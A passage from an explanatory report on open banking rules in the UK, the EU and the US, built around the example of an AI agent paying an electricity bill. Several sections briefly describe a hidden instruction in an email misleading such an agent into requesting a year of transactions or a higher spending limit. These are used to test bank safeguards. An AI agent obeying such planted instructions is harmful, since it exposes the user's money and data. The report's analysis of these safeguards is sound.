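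The limits can't stop the £30 payment on 9 July, because the bank has no way of knowing that the late fee is false. Because the user consented to a series of payments, the bank would probably treat the £30 as authorised and not owe a refund. But the money went to the electricity company, so the user can ask for it back or have it taken off the next bill. If the agent had been able to choose the payee, the money might have gone to a thief.

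The consent also has no field for the number of payments, so the user can't specify "one payment a month". An agent could make twelve payments of £10. In practice, the monthly maximum gives most of the same protection because it caps the total.

All this depends on the user approving the right account number at the start. Under PSD2, a bank that pays the account number it was given counts as having paid the correct payee, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money if the number was wrong.

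### Why banks need not offer this for bills

Although the technical standard supports the payments in the table, the nine banks don't have to make them available. The CMA required variable recurring payments only for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts, such as from a current account to savings. OBIE had proposed from the start that any duty on the nine banks should cover only sweeping, and the CMA gave the banks until July 2022 to provide it. Danske Bank's *Variable Recurring Payments* describes the service as payments between accounts the customer owns, which excludes paying the electricity company.

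Banks and providers have to agree terms for variable recurring payments for bills and shopping, which are known as commercial variable recurring payments. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, says in its *Commercial Variable Recurring Payments Model Clauses* that UK regulators chose them as a test case for "premium" interfaces, for which banks can charge. The Payment Systems Regulator's *VRP working group blueprint* (2023) listed features the industry might need to add, including clearer information in banking apps, duties on billers, a standard way of handling disputes and any further customer protection.

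Modulr, a payments company, already documents such payments in its guide for developers. The page *Creating a cVRP Consent* describes a consent for paying merchants that includes period limits and the merchant's type of business, and states whether the user will be present. An agent could use such a permission to pay the electricity bill if the bank had agreed to it and the price was acceptable.

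PSD2 lets licensed providers start payments from a user's bank account without paying the bank or signing a contract with it. An agent working through such a provider could prepare an £84 bill payment and send it to the bank, where the user would normally approve it. This permission covers one exact payment, so the user has to act every month. Many people would want an agent to pay bills unattended within limits, but the law leaves that to negotiation between banks and providers.

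### Which rules came from where

The limits in the electricity example come from both law and industry practice. PSD2 provides the right of access and the basic idea of consent, but most of the detail comes from the UK standards body that the CMA ordered the banks to create.

| What the customer gets | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A right to use a licensed provider, without a contract between provider and bank | PSD2 |
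| Access only to the accounts the customer chooses | PSD2 |
| A ban on providers changing the amount or payee | PSD2 |
| Provider certificates and the limit of four unattended data requests a day | EU technical standards |
| Free access at the nine largest UK banks, with a common pattern of permissions | CMA order |
| Named data permissions, date ranges and expiry dates | Open Banking standard |
| Maximums per payment and per period | Open Banking standard, compulsory for the nine banks only for sweeping |
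| Unattended bill payments within limits | Contracts between banks and providers |

PSD2 allows the customer and the bank to agree on spending limits for a payment instrument such as a card, but it doesn't require the bank to offer them. It is a strong access mandate with very little granularity. The CMA order adds a short granularity mandate, which a supervised standards body turned into a usable standard. If the CMA had only required access, the nine banks could have complied with a single permission to read everything in a chosen account.

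### One standard or several

The EU's regulation requires banks to follow standards issued by international or European standards organisations and to give providers free documentation. But the EU never chose a single technical standard, so several specifications developed side by side. One of the best known comes from the Berlin Group, a European industry initiative. Nordic APIs describes the group's security framework as less prescriptive than the profile that many leading open finance systems use.

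In the UK, a permission called "ReadBalances" means the same thing at each of the nine banks, and a payment that breaks the user's limits produces the same kind of error. A provider can therefore write most of its software once, and what a user learns about a permission at one bank still holds at another. An EU provider may have to support several specifications, with permissions that differ from bank to bank. To achieve the UK's consistency, the nine banks had to fund a new body and work to a timetable set by the regulator.

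The two systems also differ in who ensures that a provider reads only the data the customer allowed. The EU regulation requires the provider to have safeguards that limit it to the chosen accounts. It also lists extra bank checks on the customer's consent among the obstacles a dedicated interface may create, with good reason, since a bank can use such checks to put customers off a competitor. The UK standard handles this risk by having the bank show the provider's request unchanged, ask the customer to confirm it, and then refuse anything outside it. This refusal matters more for an AI agent than for an ordinary app because a hidden instruction can mislead the agent.

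## What did open banking achieve?

Millions of people in the UK and Brazil now use open banking, and investors have put more money into financial start-ups in countries that adopted it. There is much less evidence that it has made banking cheaper. The most careful study of borrowers found gains only for firms that had borrowed before. Officials in the EU and the UK underestimated how much open banking would cost banks.

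### How many people use it

Open Banking Limited, the company behind the UK's standards body, publishes monthly totals for the nine banks under the CMA's order. Nobody publishes official totals for the EU, so the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), which includes an evaluation of PSD2, uses private estimates. The latest figures for Open Finance, Brazil's version of open banking, come from Lopes (2026), *O novo capítulo do Open Finance já começou*, an opinion piece by the head of a company in that market. The Rio Times (2026) gives the number of interface calls (single requests from one program to another).

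| Place and date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2026 | 18.81 million user connections | Links between customers and banking brands, at the nine banks only | Open Banking Limited |
| UK, June 2026 | 40.16 million payments | Payments through open banking in one month, at the nine banks only | Open Banking Limited |
| UK, June 2026 | 2.81 billion calls | Requests to the nine banks' interfaces in one month | Open Banking Limited |
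| Europe, 2021 | 18.8 million users | A research firm's estimate, including countries outside the EU | European Commission |
| Brazil, July 2026 | 239.8 million active consents | Permissions in force, often several per person | Lopes |
| Brazil, 2024 | 102 billion calls | Requests to interfaces in one year | The Rio Times |

The UK has more open banking connections than users because someone with accounts at several brands counts once for each (The Payments Association, *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*, 2026).

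The gap is far wider in Brazil, which has more active consents than adults. Lopes considers the number of unique consents, almost 126 million, a better guide to how many people and firms take part. But according to an Agência Brasil story carried by SB24Horas, about 100 million unique consents correspond to only about 30 million people. At that ratio, 126 million would mean roughly 38 million people, or a little over a fifth of Brazilian adults, based on the adult population implied by a presentation from the central bank's governor, Galipolo (2026).

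Interface calls are an even weaker guide. The UK averaged about five calls per connection per day in June, and Brazil had a similar rate in 2024, which suggests that apps are refreshing balances in the background. In June 2026 the UK's calls rose by 4.4% while its connections fell by 4.2%.

Payments are a better measure because each one moves money for somebody. The UK averages about two payments a month per connection, and Payment Expert (2025) reported that payments grew 53% over a year. Of the 40.16 million payments in June, 7.73 million were variable recurring payments for sweeping, which stay within caps the customer approves in advance. So almost a fifth of the UK's open banking payments already use a fairly fine-grained permission.

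### Investment in new firms

Lawmakers hoped that access to bank data would help new firms challenge the banks. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this in venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. They recorded the open banking policies of 168 countries, 49 of which had adopted their main rules by October 2021. They then tracked venture capital investment in fintechs, firms that build financial services on new technology, from 2011 to 2021 in the 21 countries with good enough data.

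Countries adopted their rules in different years, so the researchers could compare each country's change after adoption with the change over the same years in other countries in its region. After adoption, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36% relative to the comparison countries, and the money invested more than doubled. For the median country, that meant seven more deals and $125 million more investment a year. Investment did not jump in the same way in other start-ups or in cryptocurrency firms, which have little use for bank data, so a general investment boom is a less likely explanation.

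The result is still fragile. Leaving out China shrinks the rise in deals to about 19%, and there would be roughly a 10% chance of seeing a gap that large if the policies had no effect. China had no open banking policy, so a slump in Chinese fintech for unrelated reasons would make its neighbours' policies look more successful than they were.

Because the study compares countries within regions, it also cannot show whether a mandate works better than the American approach of leaving access to the market. The US and Canada are the only North American countries in the sample, and neither had adopted rules, so they add almost nothing to the estimate. Brazil also adds almost nothing, because it is the only Latin American country. The estimate comes mainly from Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

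Venture capital also measures what investors expect. A funded start-up may fail or be bought by a bank, and a successful one may charge no less than banks do.

### Borrowers who gained, and some who might lose

Babina and colleagues also used a February 2020 survey of British consumers. Among those who knew whether they used open banking, about 13% did, more of them for budgeting and savings apps than for credit. People who used it to get credit were more likely to have credit cards and personal loans, perhaps partly because people looking for a loan have more reason to sign up and share their data.

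Their evidence on small firms is stronger, but it comes from a different scheme. From 2017, the nine largest UK banks had to share small business customers' data with other lenders through credit reference agencies, if the customer agreed. Only firms with annual sales below £25 million qualified. The researchers compared firms above and below that threshold, using a sample of 6,886 with sales between £10 million and £40 million.

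In a typical year, 5.3% of these firms borrowed from a new lender. The scheme raised that rate by 1.36 percentage points, or about a quarter. The increase was clear only for non-bank lenders, and interest costs fell for firms that borrowed from them. The effect appeared only among firms that already had a lender, not among those with no borrowing history, which had the most to gain from showing their accounts to a new lender.

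These firms were all too large for the CMA's open banking order, which covers businesses with a turnover of up to £6.5 million. The scheme also gave lenders a monthly summary of each account rather than live access through an interface. The study therefore shows that bank data helps lenders compete, but it does not show that open banking's interfaces or permissions produced the gain.

Sharing bank data can also hurt people who don't share. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 50 safe and 50 risky, and can't tell them apart. It charges everyone a rate based on half of them being risky. Now 30 of the safe applicants share their data and get a lower rate. Of the 70 who remain, 50 (71%) are risky, so the lender raises the rate for all of them, including the 20 safe applicants who wanted privacy.

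Babina and colleagues modelled how open banking affects customers, using figures from American mortgages and British attitudes to privacy. In the model, even the riskiest borrowers gained slightly, because easier access to data brought in more lenders. But that depended on many people refusing to share for reasons unrelated to risk, so lenders could infer little from a refusal. When the value people put on privacy fell below about 85% of the British level, some risky borrowers ended up worse off. With financial advice, where nobody uses the data to turn customers away, everyone gained no matter how much people valued privacy.

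Nam (2022), in *Open banking and customer data sharing*, studied borrowers at a fintech lender and concluded that open banking improves financial inclusion. But Dosis and Lashkarbolookie (2025), in *Collateral, Information and Welfare*, argue from theory that banks may respond to better-informed rivals by offering cheaper loans that require costly collateral, which could cancel some of the benefit.

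There is little evidence on whether open banking lowered prices. The Commission's evaluation judged it "too early to call" whether pricing for payments had become more competitive. In Brazil, Capgemini's *How to maximize the value of the Open Finance ecosystem?* (2026) counted 455 uses of the data, yet customers who valued the convenience still missed discounts and lower rates. The president of Brazil's Open Finance association expects a new way of moving loans between banks to bring rates down. Rates on unsecured loans there have plenty of room to fall, at between 4% and 20% a month. None of these studies measured how many people moved their current account to another bank, although the CMA had wanted to make comparing banks easier.

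### What it cost

The Commission's evaluation took its cost and benefit figures from a study the Commission had ordered. The figures below cover the EU and exclude the much larger cost, about €5 billion, of the extra login checks that PSD2 introduced at the same time.

| Item | One-off | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Banks: building and maintaining interfaces | €2.2 billion | €278 million |
| Banks: informing customers | None listed | €123 million |
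| Third-party providers: building and maintaining products | €140–285 million | €53 million |
| Third-party providers: registration and supervision fees | €10 million | €3 million |
| National authorities: extra supervision | None listed | €30 million |
| Gain to third-party providers from better access to the market | None listed | €1.6 billion |

At face value, the gain would repay the costs in a little over two years, but both figures are uncertain. The Commission thought the €2.2 billion was very likely too high, because banks had included general upgrades to their computer systems. The €1.6 billion went to providers, and if some of it was business they took from banks, that part was not a gain to the economy as a whole. The Commission thought it was too early for an overall verdict.

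The people it consulted were more negative. Of 66 respondents, 48 said the benefits of PSD2 as a whole did not outweigh the costs. Banks gave 29 of those answers, but the other 19 came from elsewhere.

Before PSD2, the Commission assumed that the cost of giving providers access to accounts would be limited, but an average large bank spent €14.8 million on its interfaces and a small or medium-sized one spent €430,000. In the UK, the CMA also underestimated the cost of open banking. Its estimate was £20 million, and by October 2021 the cost had passed £150 million.

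### Why some countries moved faster

Legally requiring banks to share data seems to matter. Babina and colleagues found that almost all of the rise in fintech deals came from countries that did so, with little change in countries that only encouraged sharing. They call this evidence tentative because few countries fall into each group. An earlier version of the paper, by Babina, Buchak and Gornall, reported bigger effects from more comprehensive policies, but the later version found no clear link with comprehensiveness.

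PSD2's duty to share data applied in both the UK and the EU, so it can't explain why the Commission found proportionately more use and a greater variety of services in the UK. The most obvious difference is the UK's single standard. In the EU, providers faced thousands of bank interfaces, and a new kind of firm emerged to connect to many banks and sell access to those connections. This added a cost that the UK largely avoided. Providers active in both places told the Commission that the UK's system was easier to set up.

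The Commission warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The UK had far fewer banks and supervisors to coordinate and no national borders to cross, and its customers may have been keener to use open banking. Babina and colleagues tested whether fintech deals rose more where regulators wrote the technical standards. Their estimate was positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Payments may explain part of Brazil's growth. Its central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that about 148 million individuals used in 2025. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026) describes how the central bank has connected Open Finance to Pix, including a way to pay without going through the app of the customer's bank. A Brazilian provider could therefore offer a payment method most adults already knew. Brazil's scheme also covers investments, insurance and pensions,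 while PSD2 covers only payment accounts.

Comparing countries statistically can't isolate the effect of including payments in open banking, because there are almost no data-only schemes to compare. Babina and colleagues found that, of the countries that had decided what their schemes would cover, 95% included both data and payments.

### What the law itself caused

Much of this growth might have happened anyway. Americans also came to share a lot of bank data with outside apps, though no rule in force required it. Babina and colleagues found that countries where more people trusted fintechs with their data adopted open banking sooner, so some countries with high uptake probably had willing customers already. The pandemic, which began soon after the EU's technical rules took effect, also pushed people towards digital payments. An official at a 2023 seminar summarised by Eurofi (2023) thought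 PSD2's effect was clearly positive but hard to separate from the effects of Covid.

PSD2's clearest effect was on banks' power to block third-party providers. European banks often did so before the directive, and the Commission credits it with ending that power, although many providers still complained of poor interfaces and of being blocked. The number of licensed providers in the European Economic Area, not counting banks, rose from 124 in September 2019 to 353 at the end of 2022. Access can be unreliable where it depends on private deals and screen scraping. Babina and colleagues cite one budgeting service whose connections to Canadian banks, through a large data company, had a median success rate of 44% in 2023.

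The UK's capped payments come closest to a test of requiring fine-grained permissions by law. The nine banks had to offer them for sweeping but not for bills or shopping. The banks and the technical standard were the same in both cases. By December 2025, according to Payment Expert, customers were making millions of sweeping payments a month, but the first commercial launch had still not happened. The lack of a requirement probably explains only part of the delay, because paying a shop raises questions about prices, refunds and disputes that moving money into one's own savings does not.

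## Why did many bank interfaces work badly, and how have regulators responded?

PSD2 required banks to give third-party providers access to customer accounts, but each bank built its own interface. Banks gain little from giving competitors a good connection, and a bank that wanted to keep customers in its own app could obey the law and still make its interface slow, incomplete or tedious to use. Regulators responded with guidance in 2020, then relaxed a rule that made customers log in again every 90 days. The EU's Payment Services Regulation goes further by listing obstacles that banks may not create. It will probably apply from late 2028, about 13 years after the EU adopted PSD2.

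### How a bank can comply and still lose providers their customers

Suppose the user wants to pay the €84 electricity bill through a licensed provider, and the bank must accept the order. The provider sends the user to the bank's website, which asks for a password and then a code from the user's phone. The user then has to type in their account number, which the bank already knows and which has 22 characters in Germany. Finally, the bank asks for a second code to approve the payment, and the bill is paid.

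Many customers won't complete all four steps. If, to take an invented figure, 90% of the people who start each step complete it, only 66% reach the end. These compounding losses explain why providers contest steps that look trivial to a bank.

The table lists the main obstacles and how the regulation's final text treats each one. The Council of the EU (2026) published that text in April.

| Obstacle | What happens | Rule in the new regulation |
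|---|---|---|
| Retyped account number | The user has to look up their own number and enter it on the bank's page | Banned |
| Extra authentication | The user passes two checks for one payment, or more checks than the bank's own app requires | Banned |
| Forced redirection | A user who normally logs in with a fingerprint lands on a web page that wants a password | Banned if the interface doesn't support all the bank's login methods |
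| Checks on consent | The bank asks the user to confirm the permission they gave the provider | Banned |
| Registration | The provider must sign up with each bank before connecting | Banned, apart from contact details the two firms need to exchange information |
| Saved payees only | The provider can pay only people on the user's existing list | Banned, unless the user faces the same limit in the bank's own app |
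| Domestic accounts only | The provider can't send money to an account in another country | Banned |

The ban on limiting payments to saved payees shows how requiring access can conflict with fine-grained permissions. Restricting an AI agent to people the user already pays is one of the best safeguards available. But if a bank imposes that limit on every provider, no provider can help a customer pay a new shop. The regulation stops banks from imposing the limit, but it doesn't require them to let a user choose it for one provider.

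Some interfaces worked but left out information. An agent that can't see a pending €60 card payment might pay the €84 bill from a €100 balance and leave the account €44 overdrawn. The new regulation requires banks to show providers any pending payments the customer can see. Banks must also supply the account holder's full name, answer yes or no when a provider asks whether the account holds enough for a payment, and report on the payment until it succeeds or fails. Shops need those reports because they don't want to send goods before they know the money is coming.

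Outages are harder to judge from published figures. An interface that works 99% of the time is still down for about seven hours a month. The EU's 2018 technical rules already required each bank to publish quarterly figures on availability and performance, but these miss many of the failures that matter. If a customer gives up on the account-number page, the provider is never connected and sends no request for data, so the bank records no failure. A bank could report near-perfect results even if a third of new customers gave up this way.

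### The 2020 opinion

Much of this was already illegal, because the 2018 rules banned obstacles in general terms. On 4 June 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors, issued an opinion on what counted as an obstacle. The EBA included making customers retype an account number and, generally, requiring a second check on a payment when the provider had already sent the bank every detail. It accepted redirection in principle, provided that banks did not use it to make the process harder for customers.

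An EBA opinion guides supervisors but doesn't have the force of a regulation. Nearly six years later, EU lawmakers wrote in the new regulation's preamble that providers still faced "many unjustified obstacles" and that firms and supervisors were still unsure what the ban covered. The regulation's list of obstacles is non-exhaustive, so a bank can't avoid the ban by creating an obstacle that isn't listed.

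Enforcement was the other weakness. The EU has no single authority for open banking, so a provider with customers in ten countries may have to take the same complaint to ten supervisors. In the UK, a single trustee oversaw the nine largest banks. The new regulation keeps national enforcement but makes it stricter. Supervisors must make banks remove any listed obstacle immediately, impose suitable penalties and employ enough staff.

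### The 90-day rule

Strong customer authentication means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and the customer's phone. The EU's 2018 rules let banks skip this check when someone was only looking at balances and recent transactions, except on first access or once 90 days had passed since the last check. The 90-day limit was meant to stop a thief, or an app the customer had forgotten, from reading an account indefinitely.

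People who used their bank's own app barely noticed the rule because they were logging in anyway. Someone with a budgeting app linked to four banks had to authenticate again with all four every 90 days, and the app stopped receiving data until they did. Banks also didn't have to waive the check between those dates, so they could demand it more often.

Even a good service loses customers this way. If one in five customers fails to renew each time, 41% are left after four renewals, or about a year. Renewing every 180 days would leave 64% over the same period. The one-in-five rate is only an illustration. The Council of the EU text acknowledges that a lack of data prevents any effective measurement of how many people use open banking, so the EU had no good way of measuring the real loss.

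The UK's Financial Conduct Authority changed the rule first. Since 2022, UK banks have not had to repeat the identity check after the first connection. Instead, the provider asks customers every 90 days to confirm their consent, which they can do in its app without returning to each bank. The EU made a smaller change in July 2023. It made the exemption from repeat checks compulsory for banks when a customer uses a provider, and extended the interval between checks to 180 days, but customers still had to go back to the bank for each one.

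The new regulation goes further, allowing a bank to run the check only when a provider first connects, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. After that, the provider must check the customer's identity if they look at their account data through its service 180 days or more after the last check.

Because the provider's duty arises when the customer looks at the data, an unattended agent that somebody connected and forgot could perhaps go on reading the account for years. The old rule would have ended its access, but it was a crude time limit that users hadn't chosen, and it drove away people who wanted the service along with those who had forgotten it. An expiry date set by the user would have protected people who had forgotten the service while inconveniencing those who wanted it much less.

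### The banks' case

Banks object that they pay for interfaces that help their competitors and can't recover the cost from providers. The new regulation keeps access free. EU lawmakers reason that providers have built their businesses on free access, so charging for it could significantly harm competition and innovation.

A bank that must provide free access has little reason to run its interface well unless a supervisor penalises it for failures. If the bank earned a fee for each request, it would lose money whenever the interface failed, but fees would also let banks price providers out again.

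The regulation compromises by making basic access free and allowing paid "premium" services if banks and providers agree on terms. EU lawmakers give scheduling future variable recurring payments as an example of a premium service, so the new regulation leaves capped payments to negotiation too.

Banks have a stronger argument about fraud, because they must refund unauthorised payments first, even those that a provider started. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Payment services* (2026) describes a phishing case that shows how strict this duty is. A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login there and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held in October 2026 that a bank must refund such a payment immediately, but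 can seek the money from the customer later if it proves gross negligence. The bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

The new regulation loosens the next-day refund rule for ordinary payments. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence will have up to 15 business days to investigate before it refunds the money or explains its refusal. The paragraph on payments started through a provider requires the next-day refund without this exception, so banks may have less room to refuse when a provider is involved. Banks must also monitor payments for fraud, including those from providers, and can be liable for the customer's loss if they don't. PwC Legal (2026) counts the new fraud and liability rules among the reform's three biggest changes.

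These burdens justify some checks but not others. A bank that may have to refund an €84 payment has good reason to confirm the amount and payee with the customer, and to stop a payment that looks wrong. It gains almost nothing by making customers retype their account number, because a thief who has already logged in can usually read the number off the screen. The regulation similarly bars banks from using fraud prevention as a general reason to restrict providers. They need verifiable grounds in the particular case, and must apply the same measures to their own payment services.

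### Why screen scraping survived

Under PSD2, providers could sometimes keep using the pages meant for customers, even at banks that had built a dedicated interface. These banks generally had to keep the customer pages available to providers as a fallback for outages, unless their supervisor exempted them. PSD2 also required access only to payment accounts, so an app designed to show someone's mortgage or pension often had no official interface to use. Data that an interface left out was still available on the customer's own pages.

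The new regulation largely closes this route for payment accounts. Providers must use the dedicated interface unless a supervisor has exempted the bank, though in exceptional cases they may use another safe and efficient interface. The preamble rules out access without proper identification in any circumstances. It also clarifies that providers can't demand access through anything but the dedicated interface.

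That is safer for customers, but it removes providers' alternative when a bank neglects its interface. Under PSD2, providers could sometimes use the bank's customer pages if its interface failed. Now they will have to wait for the bank to fix the fault or for a supervisor to force it to. If supervisors are as slow as they were after the 2020 opinion, providers could end up worse off than before.

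### What the new regulation requires

Every bank that offers online payment accounts must have a dedicated interface, although supervisors can exempt some, such as very small banks or those whose customers have no use for open banking. The interface must be at least as available and as fast as the bank's own app or website, with equal technical support. The regulation presumes an outage when five requests in a row get a server error or no answer within 30 seconds. Banks must publish the share of requests that succeed, along with comparable statistics for their own app or website. Planned maintenance should normally take place between midnight and 6 a.m., after a month's notice. Those hours are convenient for people but could interrupt agents that work overnight.

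Equal treatment is a limited standard, because a bank with a poor app may offer an equally poor interface. The interface must also give providers at least the information that customers see in their chosen accounts, and customers have no matching right to show providers less. Unlike the UK standard, the regulation doesn't require banks to offer narrower permissions, such as one for outgoing payments only.

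The new dashboard focuses more on withdrawing access than on narrowing it. Every bank's app or website must show customers which providers have continuing access, to which accounts, for what purpose, for how long and to which categories of data. It must also show the dates providers accessed the data. Customers can withdraw access from one provider or all of them at any time, free of charge. The provider must then stop using the data and, after 48 hours in which the customer can change their mind, delete it unless the customer chooses otherwise. Old permissions stay on record for two years.

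Lawmakers evidently worried that banks would use the dashboard against providers. Banks are not allowed to use discouraging wording or urge customers to withdraw access. Customers can't use the dashboard to connect a new provider, and one-off payments don't appear on it. These rules don't show whether people look at such dashboards or understand them.

The bank's role is mostly to display the purpose, duration and data categories that the provider reports for each consent, and the regulation still forbids the bank to verify the consent. Suppose an agent has permission to see only balances, but a hidden instruction in an email makes it request a year of transactions. If the provider's own safeguards fail, the regulation, unlike the UK standard, doesn't require the bank to refuse the request, and the ban on verifying consent may prevent it from doing so.

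The regulation does add one requirement for fine-grained control: banks must offer spending limits, which PSD2 left to agreement between banks and customers. Customers can set a maximum for each means of payment, such as bank transfers, either per transaction or over a period. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the bank must authenticate the request, and the increase takes effect after four hours unless the customer has changed or switched off the delay. An attacker who tricked an agent into requesting a higher limit would therefore still have to pass the bank's authentication and, usually, wait.

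However, the limit applies to the type of payment, whichever firm or agent sends it. A user who caps transfers at €150 a day to restrict an agent also caps their own transfers. To pay €900 in rent, they have to raise the limit and wait four hours, and the higher limit then also applies to any agent with permission to make transfers.

### From the first law to the repair

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
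| November 2015 | The EU adopts PSD2 |
| January 2018 | PSD2 starts to apply |
| September 2019 | Banks must have interfaces ready for providers |
| June 2020 | The EBA issues its opinion on obstacles |
| June 2023 | The Commission proposes the Payment Services Regulation |
| July 2023 | The 90-day interval becomes 180 days |
| November 2025 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal |
| April 2026 | The Council publishes the final compromise text |
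| October 2026 | The Council formally adopts its position |
| Late 2028, probably | The regulation starts to apply |

The regulation was not yet law in early November 2026. The Council adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to none, but it still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Approval looks likely because Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the committee's chair has said she would recommend accepting the Council's text without amendments.

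The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If the EU published it in January 2027, banks would have to comply from about November 2028. Radiocor's *Ue*, a newswire report on the Council's vote, instead describes the measures as taking effect gradually between 18 and 21 months after publication. On either timetable, providers would have waited about nine years since banks first had to have interfaces ready, and more than eight since the EBA's opinion.

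The EBA has to use part of the remaining time to draft technical standards on how banks report outages, how quickly they must recover from them and which banks don't have to provide an interface. The Commission would have until about 2034, seven years after the regulation enters into force, to report on whether the new access rules have increased competition and the use of open banking.

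## Why did the American open banking rule stall?

The US government finished an open banking rule in October 2024, but no bank has had to obey it. Banking groups sued the same day, the agency that wrote the rule withdrew its support under new leadership, and in October 2025 a court barred the agency from enforcing it. The agency sent a replacement to the White House for review in August 2026. By 2024, more than 100 million Americans had already let outside firms see their financial data. Without a federal rule in force, banks still largely decide which firms get access to that data and what those firms pay.

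### A short statute and a long rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to the data that financial companies hold about their accounts. The right depends on rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects customers of financial firms. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. But as the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) points out, Section 1033 doesn't settle who may act for the consumer or who pays to transfer the data.

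The CFPB's rule let any firm that followed a set consent procedure act for the customer, and it barred banks from charging for access. It covered bank accounts, credit cards and digital wallets, but exempted banks with less than $850 million in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). The largest institutions had to comply by April 2026 and the smallest covered ones by April 2030.

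The CFPB's *§ 1033.211 Covered data* lists six kinds of data that banks would have to share. An agent paying an $84 electricity bill could use most of them:

| Data | Use to the agent |
|---|---|
| 24 months of transactions, including pending ones | Checking whether anyone has already paid the bill |
| Account balance | Checking that there is enough money |
| Upcoming bills | Seeing whether the user has already scheduled the payment |
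| Account and routing numbers | Arranging a payment from the account |
| Account terms, such as fees | Seeing what an overdraft would cost |
| Name, address, email and phone number | Confirming whose account it is |

The American rule mainly grants a right to read account data. PSD2 lets a provider send the bank a payment order, whereas the American rule would give the provider account and routing numbers, which it could use to arrange a transfer through the ordinary bank transfer network. Those numbers don't limit the amount or the payee, so the user would depend on the agent's maker to keep payments under $90. A bank could supply a substitute account number, as long as it didn't do so as a pretext for holding back competitors.

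Under the CFPB's rule, banks would also have to refuse any provider that tried to use a customer's own login to enter the new interface built for outside firms.

### What the customer would have signed

Before reading any data, a provider would have to give the customer a clear, separate document to sign. It would have to name the provider and the bank, list the categories of data the provider wanted, describe the service, and explain how long collection would last and how to revoke access. *Authorized Third Parties*, in the government's online collection of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out what the provider would have to promise in return.

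The main promise was to collect, use and keep only the data reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested. A budgeting app could not sell transactions or use them for targeted advertising or cross-selling, but it could use data where reasonably necessary to improve the product the customer had requested. An AI company might rely on that exception to train its agent on users' transactions, and it's unclear how much the exception would allow.

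Permission would last at most a year, after which the provider would need a new signature. That would suit an unattended agent fairly well. A forgotten agent would lose access within a year, whereas the EU's new regulation might let it read the account for much longer. Annual renewal would also lose fewer customers than the EU's old 90-day check. If one in five again failed to renew each time, 80% would remain after a year, compared with 41% under the 90-day check.

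Revoking permission had to be free and as easy as granting it. The provider then had to tell the bank, any aggregator (a company that connects many banks to many apps) and every other firm that had received the data. All of them had to stop collecting data, and could keep what they already had only if the service still needed it. A provider that passed data to another firm, as one agent might pass work to another, had to bind that firm by contract to the same limits.

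These protections are substantial, but most of them are promises by the provider. The categories in the document only had to be about as specific as the six in the table. An American customer might see only "transaction information", while the UK standard separates money coming in from money going out. The provider also didn't have to let the customer refuse one category and accept the rest. The rule therefore required access to data and limited the purposes it could be used for, but it gave customers little power to set finer limits themselves.

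### From lawsuit to injunction

Forcht Bank, the Bank Policy Institute and the Kentucky Bankers Association sued the CFPB on the day it issued the rule. They argued that the agency had exceeded its powers. According to American Banker's *Banks gaining upper hand as fight over open banking heats up*, they also argued that the rule endangered the banking system by limiting banks' discretion to refuse third parties.

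Part of that complaint is reasonable. Unlike PSD2, the American rule did not require providers to hold a licence, and it left the existing rules on who bears losses unchanged. Banks could refuse access on security grounds but otherwise had to grant it to any firm that completed the paperwork.

The rule came out three months before a change of president, and the CFPB's new leaders turned against it. In May 2025 the agency told the court that its own rule was "unlawful". *CFPB Plans to Ask Court to Vacate Biden Open Banking Rule*, a Bloomberg Law article, cites unnamed industry sources who said the agency wanted the court to strike the rule down and would then write one that let banks charge for data and limited their liability for breaches. The judge allowed the Financial Technology Association, a trade group for fintechs, to defend the rule in the agency's place.

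Then JPMorgan Chase announced fees for access to customer data. According to Banking Dive, a trade publication, fintech lobbyists presented the fees as a threat to cryptocurrency, which the Trump administration wanted to promote. In July the CFPB dropped its attempt to kill the rule and promised to rewrite it quickly. The court paused the case, and in August the agency published 36 questions about fees, security, privacy and who may act for a consumer.

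The old deadlines still stood, so the banks returned to court. On 29 October 2025 the judge suspended the deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. The agency and the Financial Technology Association appealed, but in March 2026 the appeals court put the case on hold until the rewrite was done. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The rule remains in the federal code (Bloom Credit, *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*, 2026), but examiners can't cite a bank for breaking it.

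The rewrite took longer than the agency had promised. In late 2025 the CFPB expected to run out of money and planned to issue a rule without first asking for public comment. It reportedly went back to seeking comment after getting new funds, according to the law firm Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*. In early August 2026 it sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews major regulations. The usual 90-day limit for such reviews passed in early November, and by early December there was no sign that the CFPB had published the proposal.

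Publication would typically be followed by 60 days of public comment and then a final rule. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fee terms. A former CFPB adviser told American Banker that the first version took more than five years to write with a full staff.

The European and British duties had a firmer legal basis. PSD2 itself bars banks from insisting on a contract, and the CMA's order requires free access. Congress left the equivalent decisions to an agency, which took 14 years to make them and then had new leaders before any bank had to comply. If the first deadline had fallen before the change of president, banks would at least have built the interfaces, and abandoning the rule would have been harder.

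### The dispute over fees

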